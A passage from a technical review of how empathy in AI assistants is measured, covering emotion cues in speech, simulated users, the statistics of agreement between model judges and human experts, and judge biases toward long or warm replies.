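The emotion label raised scores by about 2.5 points for neutral speech but only about 0.1 points for expressive speech, so hiding it was fair in the expressive case. The researchers used the neutral condition without the label as a control, but anyone who ran it alone could mistake its score of 1.88 for a measure of how well the assistant listens.

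However, the assistant may not have needed the voice. A language model wrote the expressive queries and was told to make the emotion show in the wording. In one, a frustrated speaker can't believe they forgot to back up their files again. A system that read only a transcript could probably respond well. *EchoMind* (2025) avoids this problem by recording each neutrally worded script in three vocal styles, so the wording can't explain replies that suit each style.

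Whether a system can recover an emotion also depends on its equipment. In another *Sympatheia* test, ten volunteers acted out emotions in front of a webcam while speaking neutral queries. Replies scored 3.39 when the assistant received an estimate of the emotion from the speaker's face and 1.98 when it did not. It is reasonable to expect a system with a camera to notice these emotions, but not one with only a microphone.

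The comparison with other assistants was less fair when the prompt stated the emotion. Sympatheia received it in a format familiar from its training, as two numbers for how pleasant and how activated the emotion was. The other assistants had not trained on such cues and received a sentence such as "The user is angry." Sympatheia scored 4.37, against 3.64 for Kimi-Audio and 2.59 for Qwen3-Omni. When the speech was expressive and no assistant received a label, Sympatheia led Qwen3-Omni by only 4.74 to 4.69, even though Sympatheia had trained on similar synthetic queries.

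The twenty human raters also put Sympatheia first in the stated-emotion setting, at 3.86. But they rated Qwen3-Omni (3.32) above Kimi-Audio (2.95), whereas the judge scored Kimi-Audio a full point higher than Qwen3-Omni. The judge was itself a Qwen3-Omni model, so bias towards its own model family can't explain its ranking. The raters did not assess replies to expressive speech, so there are no human ratings to check the judge's scores against in that fairer setting.

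### What a transcript leaves out

A judge that reads only the transcript can tell whether "I'm so sorry" is a suitable thing to say, but not whether the assistant said it in a cheerful voice. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a test of Mandarin voice assistants, scores empathy in words and in tone separately. Qwen3-Omni's wording passed in 98.8% of replies, so a transcript-only judge would have found almost nothing wrong, but its tone passed in only 40.6%. Both passed in 40.0% of replies.

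Giving the judge a recogniser's guess at the emotion in the voice helps somewhat. In *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy*, GPT-4 rated the same spoken replies from transcripts alone and then with an emotion label for the reply's voice. The label lowered every system's average score, by 0.16 to 0.39 points. The paper's own system went from slightly above the reference replies (3.82 against 3.81) to slightly below them (3.43 against 3.48). This small reversal could be noise, but the general drop suggests that the voices were often less suitable than the words.

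A one-word label is still a crude description of a voice, since "sad" could fit both a gentle, sympathetic reply and a despondent one. The recogniser may also be wrong. Both problems limit what can be concluded from the results for Empathy Omni, which its judge scored at 3.97 out of 5, against 3.37 for OpenS2S and 2.15 for LLaMA-Omni. All three systems had to work from speech without a label, so none had an obvious advantage in information.

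Wang, Zhang and colleagues also had 25 native speakers rate the recordings. The listeners ranked the systems in the same order as the judge, but they put Empathy Omni only 0.12 points ahead of OpenS2S (4.23 against 4.11, with overlapping error margins), compared with 0.60 in the judge's scores. The listeners rated naturalness and emotional expression, whereas the judge's scores also covered whether the reply attended to the user's feelings. The listeners' ratings therefore support the judge's ranking of the voices more than its empathy scores.

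### Telling a missed emotion from a poor reply

If an assistant hears the choked Tokyo message and answers, "How exciting!", it may have thought the speaker was happy, or it may have recognised the sadness and still replied badly. The reply score is low either way. A separate question about the speaker's emotion can distinguish these two failures, which a developer would fix differently.

EchoEval contains such questions about 1,000 recordings by 20 professional actors. Some have neutral words and an emotional voice, some are sarcastic, and in others the emotion changes partway through. If three reviewers did not all agree that a recording conveyed the intended emotion, the actor recorded it again. This is evidence that the emotion can be identified from the recording, although confirming an intended emotion is easier than naming it unprompted.

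GPT-4o scores perception by comparing the system's description of the user with human annotations. A system that gets the main emotion wrong can't score above 5 out of 10 for perception, however well it describes the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the wording and the voice of the reply. The results for five of the thirteen systems show why the separation is useful:

| System | Perception (0–10) | Reasoning (0–10) | Reply wording (1–5) | Reply voice (1–5) |
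|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoChat | 8.23 | 8.43 | 4.61 | 4.65 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.84 | 5.48 | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| Kimi-Audio | 6.67 | 3.70 | 3.45 | 3.42 |
| BLSP-Emo | 6.65 | 3.19 | 3.22 | Text only |
| OpenS2S | 2.86 | 3.77 | 3.85 | 3.82 |

BLSP-Emo recognised emotions fairly well but wrote weak replies. OpenS2S recognised emotions very poorly but worded its replies better than Kimi-Audio did, perhaps because they were warm enough to suit many emotions. It may also have responded to something in the voice that it could not describe when asked, in which case its perception score understates its ability.

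All the systems were given the same recordings, but EchoChat had an advantage in the reasoning test. GPT-5.1 wrote the reasoning examples in EchoChat's training data and also drafted the benchmark's reference reasoning, which three annotators with backgrounds in psychology then revised. EchoChat may score well partly because it reasons in GPT-5.1's style. The judge of reply wording is also given parts of this reference, so the advantage could carry over to the wording scores. On VStyle, an outside test of empathetic speech, EchoChat and Qwen3-Omni were practically tied, though both scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly separate them.

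Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the judges' ratings with people's on part of the benchmark and found rank correlations of 0.88 for perception, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.83 for replies. They also had three annotators rate 20 multi-turn samples from each of six systems. EchoChat again came first, scoring 4.90 for content, compared with 4.50 for Qwen3-Omni.

Their error analysis follows individual cases from one stage to the next. EchoChat's reasoning was correct in 71% of the cases where its perception was correct, and its reply was correct in 68% of the cases where its reasoning was correct. So even the best system often failed to turn a sound understanding into a good reply. To know how much perception matters, a researcher would also need the rate of good replies after a wrong perception. If that rate were nearly as high as the rate after a correct one, better emotion recognition would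 do little for users.

This kind of analysis needs perception and reply scores for the same items. EchoMind provides them by using the same recordings at every stage. *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (2026) also has separate tasks for tracking emotions, finding their causes and replying. Asking the perception question in a separate run is safer, because asking it first could make the generator focus more on the emotion. Even then, a correct answer doesn't prove that the generator used the emotion when it wrote its reply.

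### A simulated user whose emotion changes

In text, the generator usually has to find out a hidden emotion by asking, so the test needs someone to answer. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, use a language model to play a person seeking support. The same model also keeps the score:

1. It writes a persona from three character keywords, three sentences the person might say to friends, and an age.
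2. It adds a background event, a goal for the conversation and rules for how the character would react to different kinds of reply. These fit a hidden intention drawn from a prepared list, such as wanting to vent without getting advice.
3. The conversation starts with an emotion score, e₀.
4. After each reply from the generator, the simulated user reasons about its effect on the character and updates the score:

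   (eₜ, thoughts) = f_emo(character, conversation, eₜ₋₁)

5. It then writes the character's next message:

   message = f_reply(character, conversation, eₜ, thoughts)

6. The generator receives only the message. The emotion score at the end of the conversation is the generator's result.

For example, a character who wants to vent about a manager might receive a five-step plan, lose ten points and answer, "I guess I could try that." A generator that detects the lack of enthusiasm could ask whether the character wants advice. All generators meet the same characters, but the conversations soon diverge, and a generator that asks good questions gets more information, which is part of the skill being tested.

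Across 100 scenarios, the average final score ranged from 19.1 for Qwen2.5-72B to 79.9 for GPT-4o-Latest, both now old models. To support the method, Zhang and colleagues report that the emotion score correlated at 0.82 with ratings based on a questionnaire about counselling relationships and at 0.79 with ratings of the dialogue's empathy. But DeepSeek-V3 played the user, tracked the emotion score and produced both sets of ratings, so the correlations mainly show that one model is consistent with itself.

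Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with other models gave similar rankings of ten generators, with rank correlations of at least 0.84. The rankings are therefore less likely to result from a quirk of one model, though all the models could share the same mistake.

As a more independent check, four people read 100 dialogue contexts with the same information as the simulated user and judged whether the emotion score should go up or down. The simulation's answers matched an individual annotator's 85.3% of the time on average, while the annotators' answers matched one another's 78.5% of the time. This is encouraging, but the final result also depends on the size of each change, which the annotators did not judge. They also knew the character's hidden intention, so their answers can't show whether the generator could have worked it out.

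### Keeping the user's inner state separate

*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the simulated user into three roles. A *Thinker* updates the user's thoughts, emotion and goals after each reply, a *Talker* writes the next message, and an *Evaluator* scores the conversation from the user's point of view. The system keeps one memory for the generator and a fuller one for the user.

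| Role | Conversation | User profile | Inner state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Yes | No | No |
| Thinker | Yes | Yes | Writes and updates it |
| Talker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator | Yes | Yes | Full history |

The profile covers the person's personality, circumstances and problem, and the kind of help they want. Ye and colleagues give the example of two people who have each failed at a presentation and are told, "Don't be too hard on yourself." A perfectionist may feel that this dismisses their sense of responsibility, while someone more resilient may find it encouraging. An outside judge could give the sentence a high empathy score in both cases. The Evaluator can score it differently for each person, but this is fair only if the conversation has given the generator some sign of which person it is talking to.

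To test the Evaluator, 50 participants discussed their own problems with five chatbots and rated the conversations afterwards. These ratings come from the recipients themselves. Ye and colleagues kept 183 conversations and had four models rate them with increasing amounts of information. The correlations with participants' ratings for Qwen3-235B, the model they chose as Evaluator, included:

| Quality | Conversation only | With profile | With profile and simulated inner state |
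|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Suitability of the response | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Adapting the support strategy | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Improvement in mood | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Safety | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The extra information helped most in judging whether the support suited the person, but it did not help every judge on every question. GPT-4's correlation for empathy, for example, fell from 0.35 with the conversation alone to 0.33 with all the information. Even the better correlations are moderate, so the Evaluator is a rough substitute for asking the recipient.

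In this test, the Thinker guessed the inner states of real people. The judge received no report of what they had felt, which makes the gain more impressive. But the participants wrote their own messages, so the test did not cover the Talker. In a separate comparison of 50 dialogues, human raters preferred the full simulator to one with only a basic profile 64% of the time, though a convincing conversation may still leave out the facts that determine the score.

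### When the hidden state never shows

A simulated user can have detailed thoughts and feelings that never affect its messages. The generator then has the same problem as with an ambiguous message in EmpatheticDialogues, only over a longer conversation.

*EMPA* shows how much a score can depend on information outside the text. The researchers took 251 replies that suited a simulated user's needs and reversed some of the user's priorities, leaving the conversation and reply unchanged. For example, a user who had wanted analysis might prefer plain, everyday language. The score fell in 72.5% of cases. The average drop was 1.22 points from an original average of 2.61, though the median drop was only 0.17.

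This is evidence that the score responds to individual needs, as the researchers intended. But the generator could not detect the change, because its input was the same. In a live conversation, a user with different needs would probably have said different things, so the drop is fair only to the extent that the simulator writes those different messages.

Language models may also make the opposite mistake and reveal too much. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) criticises existing simulators for mostly playing cooperative people, who rarely hold back information or resist advice. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), participants found that a simulated client lacked the ambiguity and resistance of real distress. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) adds that simulators don't explicitly model how several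 needs coexist and change during a conversation. A generator that does well with a user who answers every question openly may do much worse with one who keeps saying they're fine.

People can play the difficult users instead. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), eight experienced counsellors played challenging clients based on their professional experience, rated the conversations and explained where the systems failed. Their behaviour is more credible than a model's, but they were still acting, and eight counsellors can't test every new system.

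A researcher who needs a simulator can check whether its hidden states are recoverable. Readers who see only the conversation could try to pick the user's hidden intention from a list of, say, five. If they are right about 20% of the time, they are only guessing. The generator may simply not have asked, so the researcher should also insert a direct question, such as "Would you like advice, or would you rather I just listened?" If the simulator answers truthfully, the generator could have found out the intention by asking, but if a simulator assigned to vent asks for advice, the test is unfair.

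The generator can take the same quiz after the conversation, which gives it a perception score. If readers identify the intention and the generator doesn't, it has missed the evidence. If both identify it and the emotion score is still low, the problem is more likely to be its replies.

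## How closely model judges agree with human raters

Researchers usually defend a model judge's scores by showing that they agree with human ratings of the same replies. But a judge can rank the replies as a person would while scoring them all too high, or match the average human score while getting the order wrong, and different statistics detect these faults.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a person scores four replies to the promotion message 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the replies in the same order as the person but scores each one a point too high.

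The *correlation* measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

correlation = covariance of the scores / (SD of human scores × SD of judge scores)

SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of spread. The correlation here is 1, because the formula ignores any difference in the average score.

*Weighted kappa* takes that difference into account. It extends Cohen's kappa to rating scales by treating a large disagreement as worse than a small one. The usual version squares the differences:

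weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between paired scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance value is the average squared difference across all possible pairings of a human score with a judge score. In the example, the chance value is 3.5 and the average squared difference between the human and judge scores for the same reply is 1, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71.

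The *intraclass correlation* divides the variation in scores into differences between replies (MSR), differences between the raters' averages (MSC) and whatever is left over (MSE). With n replies and k raters, it has two common versions:

consistency = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

absolute agreement = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) / n)

In the example, MSR is 3.33, MSC is 2 and MSE is 0. Consistency is 1 because a constant gap between raters doesn't affect it. Absolute agreement is 3.33 / (3.33 + 2 × 2/4) = 0.77 because the judge's leniency adds the last term to the denominator.

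Two more invented judges show how the measures can diverge when the human scores are again 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| Judge's scores | Fault | Correlation | Weighted kappa | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | One point lenient | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | Swaps the middle replies | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 4, 4, 5, 5 | Lenient, and uses only the top of the scale | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

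The judge that swaps two replies has better absolute agreement than the first judge, even though only the first ranks all four correctly. The third judge has a high correlation but would be useless for deciding whether a reply is good enough to send. Its consistency is also lower, because that measure falls when a judge's scores are less spread out than the person's.

### A model judge and three communication experts

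The most detailed study of agreement on empathy is by Kumar and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. It covers 200 conversations, 50 for each of the four frameworks compared earlier, and 21 questions across the frameworks. The three experts were co-authors of the study: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each gave 1,050 ratings. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw the conversation but no emotion label.

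Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the judge and the experts, and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. The preprint's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but its results section and question-by-question values both support 0.33.

The comparison between 0.58 and 0.60 slightly favors the judge. Kumar and colleagues compared individual experts with each other, but compared the judge with the median of all three experts' scores, which is a steadier target. Under simple assumptions about the experts' errors, a fourth expert who agreed with each of the three at 0.58 would agree with their average at about 0.67. The judge's 0.60 is therefore close to expert level but still below it.

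A supplementary table in the preprint gives lower values, with medians of 0.53 for Gemini, 0.40 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the prompt included sample ratings. Kumar and colleagues do not explain why Gemini's figures differ. The table may compare the models with one expert at a time.

The experts might also have agreed more with each other if they had received more training. They received only a brief overview of each framework, whereas communication researchers normally train raters together until they reach a set level of agreement. Trained raters using another scale for supportive messages have reached 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic.

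Results for single questions varied much more than the medians suggest:

| Question | Between experts (median pair) | Judge and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Would feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Empathy (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
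| Relevance (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Dismissal is harder to spot than encouragement because it can sound friendly. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal problem as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others took it as validation, encouragement or understanding.

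The judge's low score on dismissal is worrying because such a judge could give a good score to a reply that brushes off someone in distress. Kappa tends to be low when a behaviour is rare, which may account for part of the low score, but the experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations. In the supplementary table, all three models scored between 0.05 and 0.14 on this question, whichever prompt they received.

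The two EmpatheticDialogues questions are the most relevant to studies that hide the emotion label. The judge fell short of the experts on both, and crowdworkers agreed with the experts about relevance much more than the judge did. Crowdworkers also did better than the judge on fluency and on EPITOME's emotional reactions, which leaves the judge ahead on 18 of the 21 questions. However, the nine Perceived Empathy questions overlap heavily and should not count as separate successes.

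With only 50 conversations per framework, a kappa of 0.60 could plausibly reflect a true value from about 0.4 to 0.75. The pattern across questions is more convincing than any single row. The judge tended to agree more with experts on questions where experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67 across questions). This correlation was much weaker for crowdworkers (0.17).

The crowdworkers had less help than the judge, whose prompt included the long guide and sample ratings. They also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give supporters credit for good intentions. The recipients' ratings could also serve as a standard, and they were closer to the crowdworkers' than to the experts'.

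The supporters in these conversations were all people, and some of them replied clumsily. Replies from current models are more uniformly polite and fluent, so the differences a judge has to detect are subtler. The same judge may therefore agree less with human raters on generated replies than on human-written ones.

### Why F1 scores mislead

Many studies treat the experts' median score as the correct answer and report F1, the measure used earlier to compare emotion labels. This makes each point on the scale a separate category, so only an exact match counts. The judge that scored every reply one point too high would get an F1 of 0, even though it ranked all four replies correctly.

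F1 also depends on the number of points on the scale, since an exact match is easier with fewer choices. The experts' F1 averaged 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME's three-point scale and 32.0 on the seven-point Perceived Empathy scale. By weighted kappa, however, they agreed more on Perceived Empathy (mean 0.60) than on EPITOME (mean 0.46).

F1 can also be misleadingly high when experts give most replies the same score. If they give 90 of 100 replies a 0, a judge that always answers 0 gets an F1 of 0.95 for that category. Its weighted kappa is 0 because it doesn't distinguish between replies.

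Some researchers simplify the scale to two categories, such as low and high empathy, but the measured agreement then depends on where they divide it. One expert and the crowdworkers had an F1 of 16.4 on the full scale when rating whether a reply would make someone feel accepted. With two categories, the F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the dividing point, so a researcher could choose the point that gives the highest agreement without changing any ratings.

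### Four judges on counselling replies

MentalAlign-70k is much larger and consists mostly of generated replies. Each of its 1,000 messages has ten replies: the original from the counselling dataset and one from each of nine language models. Badawi and colleagues did not tell their three experts where the replies came from. The model judges were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini.

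Before calculating the intraclass correlations, the researchers averaged each source's scores over the 1,000 messages. They left out one related model for each judge to reduce self-preference, so each coefficient compares nine averages. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 1,000 random samples of the sources, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the coefficient each time. Leniency is the judge's mean score minus the experts' mean score:

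| Judge | Quality | Consistency (95% interval) | Absolute agreement | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Guidance | 0.88 (0.76–0.98) | 0.84 | +0.25 |
| | Informativeness | 0.92 (0.83–0.97) | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| | Empathy | 0.91 (0.43–0.96) | 0.47 | +0.64 |
| GPT-4o | Guidance | 0.85 (0.65–0.98) | 0.48 | +0.77 |
| | Informativeness | 0.86 (0.66–0.96) | 0.68 | +0.46 |
| | Empathy | 0.84 (0.33–0.89) | 0.29 | +0.82 |
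| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Guidance | 0.86 (0.56–0.96) | 0.68 | +0.49 |
| | Informativeness | 0.88 (0.52–0.96) | 0.88 | +0.12 |
| | Empathy | 0.84 (0.40–0.92) | 0.38 | +0.70 |
| o4-mini | Guidance | 0.95 (0.74–0.98) | 0.79 | +0.44 |
| | Informativeness | 0.92 (0.64–0.98) | 0.91 | −0.14 |
| | Empathy | 0.88 (0.48–0.95) | 0.50 | +0.58 |

The judges' consistency on empathy appears nearly as high as on guidance and informativeness, but the intervals for empathy are wider. Absolute agreement on empathy is no better than 0.50, and every judge scored replies at least half a point higher than the experts did. An average of 4.7 from one of these judges corresponds to about 4.0 from the experts.

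The original counselling replies probably explain much of the uncertainty. The published averages imply that the experts gave these replies about 2.8 for empathy, while the nine language models averaged between 3.6 and 4.6. The original replies account for roughly two thirds of the variation between sources in the experts' empathy scores, but any one source is missing from about 35% of the random samples. Without the original replies, the judge has to rank models that differ by less than a point, and consistency can fall sharply.

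The high coefficients for empathy therefore mainly show that judges and experts both rated the original replies lowest. They are weaker evidence that a judge could tell two good language models apart. The original replies also scored lowest on guidance, averaging about 2.1, but the language models differed more on guidance than on empathy, ranging from 3.1 to 4.5.

Relevance, one of the two meanings of appropriateness, had consistency between 0.31 and 0.73, and safety between 0.26 and 0.69. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judges lack the specialised knowledge to assess these qualities. The figures for o4-mini point to a simpler explanation, at least in part:

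| Quality | Variation between sources (MSR) | Variation left over (MSE) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.95 |
| Safety | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.26 |

The leftover disagreement was smaller for safety. Consistency was low because nearly every source had a high safety score, so there was little to rank. The smaller disagreement doesn't make o4-mini a dependable safety judge, because a safety judge needs to detect rare dangerous replies, and one such reply among 1,000 would hardly change a source's average.

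### What averaging conceals

Badawi and colleagues averaged the scores to remove noise from individual conversations. Averaging is reasonable for comparing models, but it hides how often the judge and the experts disagree about individual replies.

The paper's error figures, calculated from about 8,900 single replies per judge, make it possible to recover that agreement. If D is the mean squared difference between the judge's and the experts' scores, then

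correlation = (SD_human² + SD_judge² + leniency² − D) / (2 × SD_human × SD_judge)

For Claude's empathy scores, this gives (0.979² + 0.720² + 0.641² − 1.181) / (2 × 0.979 × 0.720) = 0.50. The ranges across all four judges are:

| Quality | Consistency, averaged by source | Correlation, single replies |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 0.53–0.61 |
| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | 0.54–0.62 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 0.47–0.50 |
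| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | 0.33–0.44 |

A correlation of 0.50 means that a judge's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the experts' scores. Consistency for single replies would be even lower, because the judges spread their empathy scores less widely than the experts did. Correlations for relevance are also somewhat lower than those for empathy for single replies, but the gap is much smaller than the averaged figures suggest.

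In one published example, experts and GPT-4o scored the empathy of ten replies to a user who described constant worries and feeling fat. The experts' scores were 3 for seven replies, 4 for two and 5 for one. GPT-4o gave nine replies a 5, so the reply the experts rated highest tied with eight others.

Subtracting the average leniency would not solve this. For Claude's empathy scores, it would reduce the typical error on a single reply from 1.09 points to 0.88, but the nine tied replies would still be tied.

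Some of the remaining error may come from the experts. The paper does not report how well the three agreed with one another, so readers cannot tell whether a correlation of 0.50 is poor or about as good as a fourth expert would achieve. The level of agreement among the experts in the previous study suggests that the noise in human ratings could be considerable.

### A perfect score for the strongest system

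A judge's leniency can also depend on which system wrote the reply. EmplifAI, the Japanese dataset by She and colleagues, contains short dialogues between patients with chronic illnesses and their supporters. The researchers had several language models write such dialogues for 100 situations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them from 1 to 5, and three crowdworkers rated each dialogue from four of the systems. LLM-jp and Swallow are smaller models that had received further training on EmplifAI. The results for general empathy were:

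| System | Judge's mean | Human mean | Leniency | Correlation across dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | +0.97 | Undefined |
| DeepSeek (distilled Qwen 32B) | 4.25 | 4.04 | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp | 2.47 | 3.27 | −0.80 | 0.61 |
| Swallow | 2.30 | 3.16 | −0.86 | 0.46 |

The judge gave all 100 GPT-o3-pro dialogues a 5 for empathy. Because these scores don't vary, their correlation with human ratings is undefined. On the four qualities where GPT-o3-pro's scores did vary, correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.16, and none was statistically significant. One of these qualities, empathy towards the patient's specific emotion, had a mean of 4.99, so the dialogues lost only one point in total. A correlation based on so little variation is weak evidence of how closely the judge agrees with human raters.

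The judge scored GPT-o3-pro 0.75 points higher than DeepSeek on empathy, whereas people rated them practically the same. People rated GPT-o3-pro slightly lower on harmlessness and on giving the patient a sense of security.

The judge's leniency averages only −0.12 across the four systems because large errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. The judge overrated the strongest system and underrated the two weakest, so subtracting a single correction from every score would leave almost all of the error in place.

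She and colleagues examined the dialogues with the largest disagreements and asked Gemini to explain its scores. They concluded that Gemini rewarded polite wording, accurate information and suitable advice, while people cared more about whether the supporter acknowledged the patient's feelings. In one case GPT-o3-pro pointed out the patient's mistake and said it was not too late to correct it. Their conclusion is plausible, but Gemini's explanations may not reflect what determined its scores.

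They also suspect that a judge cannot properly assess a model more capable than itself. They did not try a stronger judge, so it is equally possible that the rubric's top score was too easy to reach. The good correlations for weaker systems may partly reflect easy cases, because a dialogue in the wrong format automatically received the lowest score.

### Ranking systems and scoring single replies

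The same difference between single replies and averages appears with newer judges. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 responses from 25 models to everyday requests. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the responses, each skipping those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The ratings covered five qualities (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity), so the study is only indirect evidence about empathy.

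On single responses, the correlations between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 across the five qualities. After averaging by model, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.63, with a mean of 0.51. These figures are uncertain because there were only 25 models. For responsiveness, the quality closest to general helpfulness, the correlation was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.86.

People often disagreed about single responses. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.18 for responsiveness to 0.43 for guardedness. Each model's average rested on a median of 37 human ratings, which reduced the noise without removing it. Even a perfect judge cannot agree fully with noisy ratings:

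highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the human averages)

Here, reliability is the correlation expected between two equally large sets of human ratings of the same models. Comparing the judges with this limit gives a fairer picture of their performance:

| Quality | Reliability of human averages | Highest expected correlation | Observed correlation with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
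| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Deference | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The judges agreed with human raters on verbosity about as closely as the human data allowed. They fell well short of that limit on deference, though with a sample of 25 models this could be partly chance.

Ranking systems is easier than scoring single replies because many of the judge's errors cancel out in an average. A judge may be too harsh on one reply and too generous on the next. If these errors are independent, the typical error in a system's average over n replies is

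error of the average = √(shared error² + single-reply error² / n)

The shared error is the amount by which the judge scores every reply from that system too high or too low. If it is zero, averaging reduces Claude's remaining error from 0.88 points on a single empathy score to about 0.09 over 100 replies and 0.03 over 1,000. In MentalAlign-70k, experts rated GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B highest for empathy, with averages of 4.60 and 4.36. A judge with errors of this size could easily tell the two models apart by their averages over 1,000 replies, but not by one reply from each.

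Averaging scores over more dialogues doesn't remove an error the judge makes across all of them. The ranking doesn't change if the judge adds the same amount to every system's score, but in EmplifAI it added 0.97 to GPT-o3-pro's and 0.21 to DeepSeek's. Scoring another 10,000 dialogues would only make the resulting false lead look more certain.

Measured agreement also depends on which systems are compared. Including a weak model or an unusually cold human reply raises the coefficient for the whole set, because the judge can easily tell it from the others. Agreement among systems of similar quality is therefore more useful to a researcher choosing between two strong generators.

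Other uses depend on the scores of individual replies. A developer might have a chatbot write five answers and send the one with the highest empathy score, or use each score as a reward in training. In both cases the judge must distinguish between replies by the same model to the same message. The correlations of about 0.5 for empathy in MentalAlign-70k come from a mixture of models and messages, so they may overstate how well a judge can do this.

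## Systematic errors in model judges' scores

Averaging scores doesn't remove errors that a judge repeats for every reply of a certain kind. For example, a judge that overrates long replies will make a generator that writes long replies look more empathetic. Researchers have measured most of these biases on other tasks, such as medical answers, summaries and creative writing, so the biases may be larger or smaller for empathy.

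### Longer replies

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that US doctors had asked during their work, then had the same models rank the answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and its position in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the gain ranged from 1.66 to 3.00 places.

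Some of the longer answers may have deserved their rank, since completeness was one of the five criteria. Completeness is a less plausible explanation for the results of another group's experiment, which Ansari and colleagues also describe. Some judges still gave long medical answers high scores when the researchers paired those answers with unrelated questions.

Both model judges and people prefer longer replies. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a preference for length of 17.3% among model judges and 12.9% among human raters. If the human preference is reasonable, only the 4.4-point difference counts as the judges' error.

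A longer reply has more room for the things a rubric rewards, such as a validating phrase, a reference to what the person said and a question. A judge may give credit for each without deducting anything for the extra reading. In the study by Contreras, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People may be better at distinguishing long answers from wordy ones, though noise in their ratings also lowers their correlation.

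Length matters especially when a study compares models with people. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama were much longer than those from therapists. A judge that prefers the models' replies in such a comparison may be responding to their length.

Researchers can measure this bias with a formula from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026):

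length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

For empathy, human raters would have to decide which reply in each pair is better. If a judge is right in 85% of the pairs where the better reply is longer and 60% of the pairs where it is shorter, the judge has a length bias of 25 points.

The simplest remedy is to limit the length of replies when generating them. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* told its models to write between 100 and 150 words. The judge's prompt can also penalize length. For emotional-support replies, *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) has the judge reduce a winning reply's margin by one level if the reply is 300–480 words long, and requires much better content from longer replies. This rule would not stop a 150-word answer to the promotion message from beating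 an equally good 30-word one, because both are under 300 words.

### Warm wording

Many empathy rubrics ask for warmth, so a judge that rewards it is partly following instructions. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had judges score affective empathy from 1 to 3, and their description of a 3 includes "conveying warmth and understanding". Rewarding warmth becomes an error when the warm words show no understanding or don't suit the situation. Someone who asks how to report a bullying manager by tomorrow, for example, may want clear steps more than warmth.

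*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* shows how much tone can change a score. The researchers trained three small models on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. One version of the training data kept the original answers, and another rewrote them in a warm tone. GPT-4o then scored the models' replies to counselling questions from 1 to 5:

| Model | Before training | Trained on original answers | Trained on warm rewrites |
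|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
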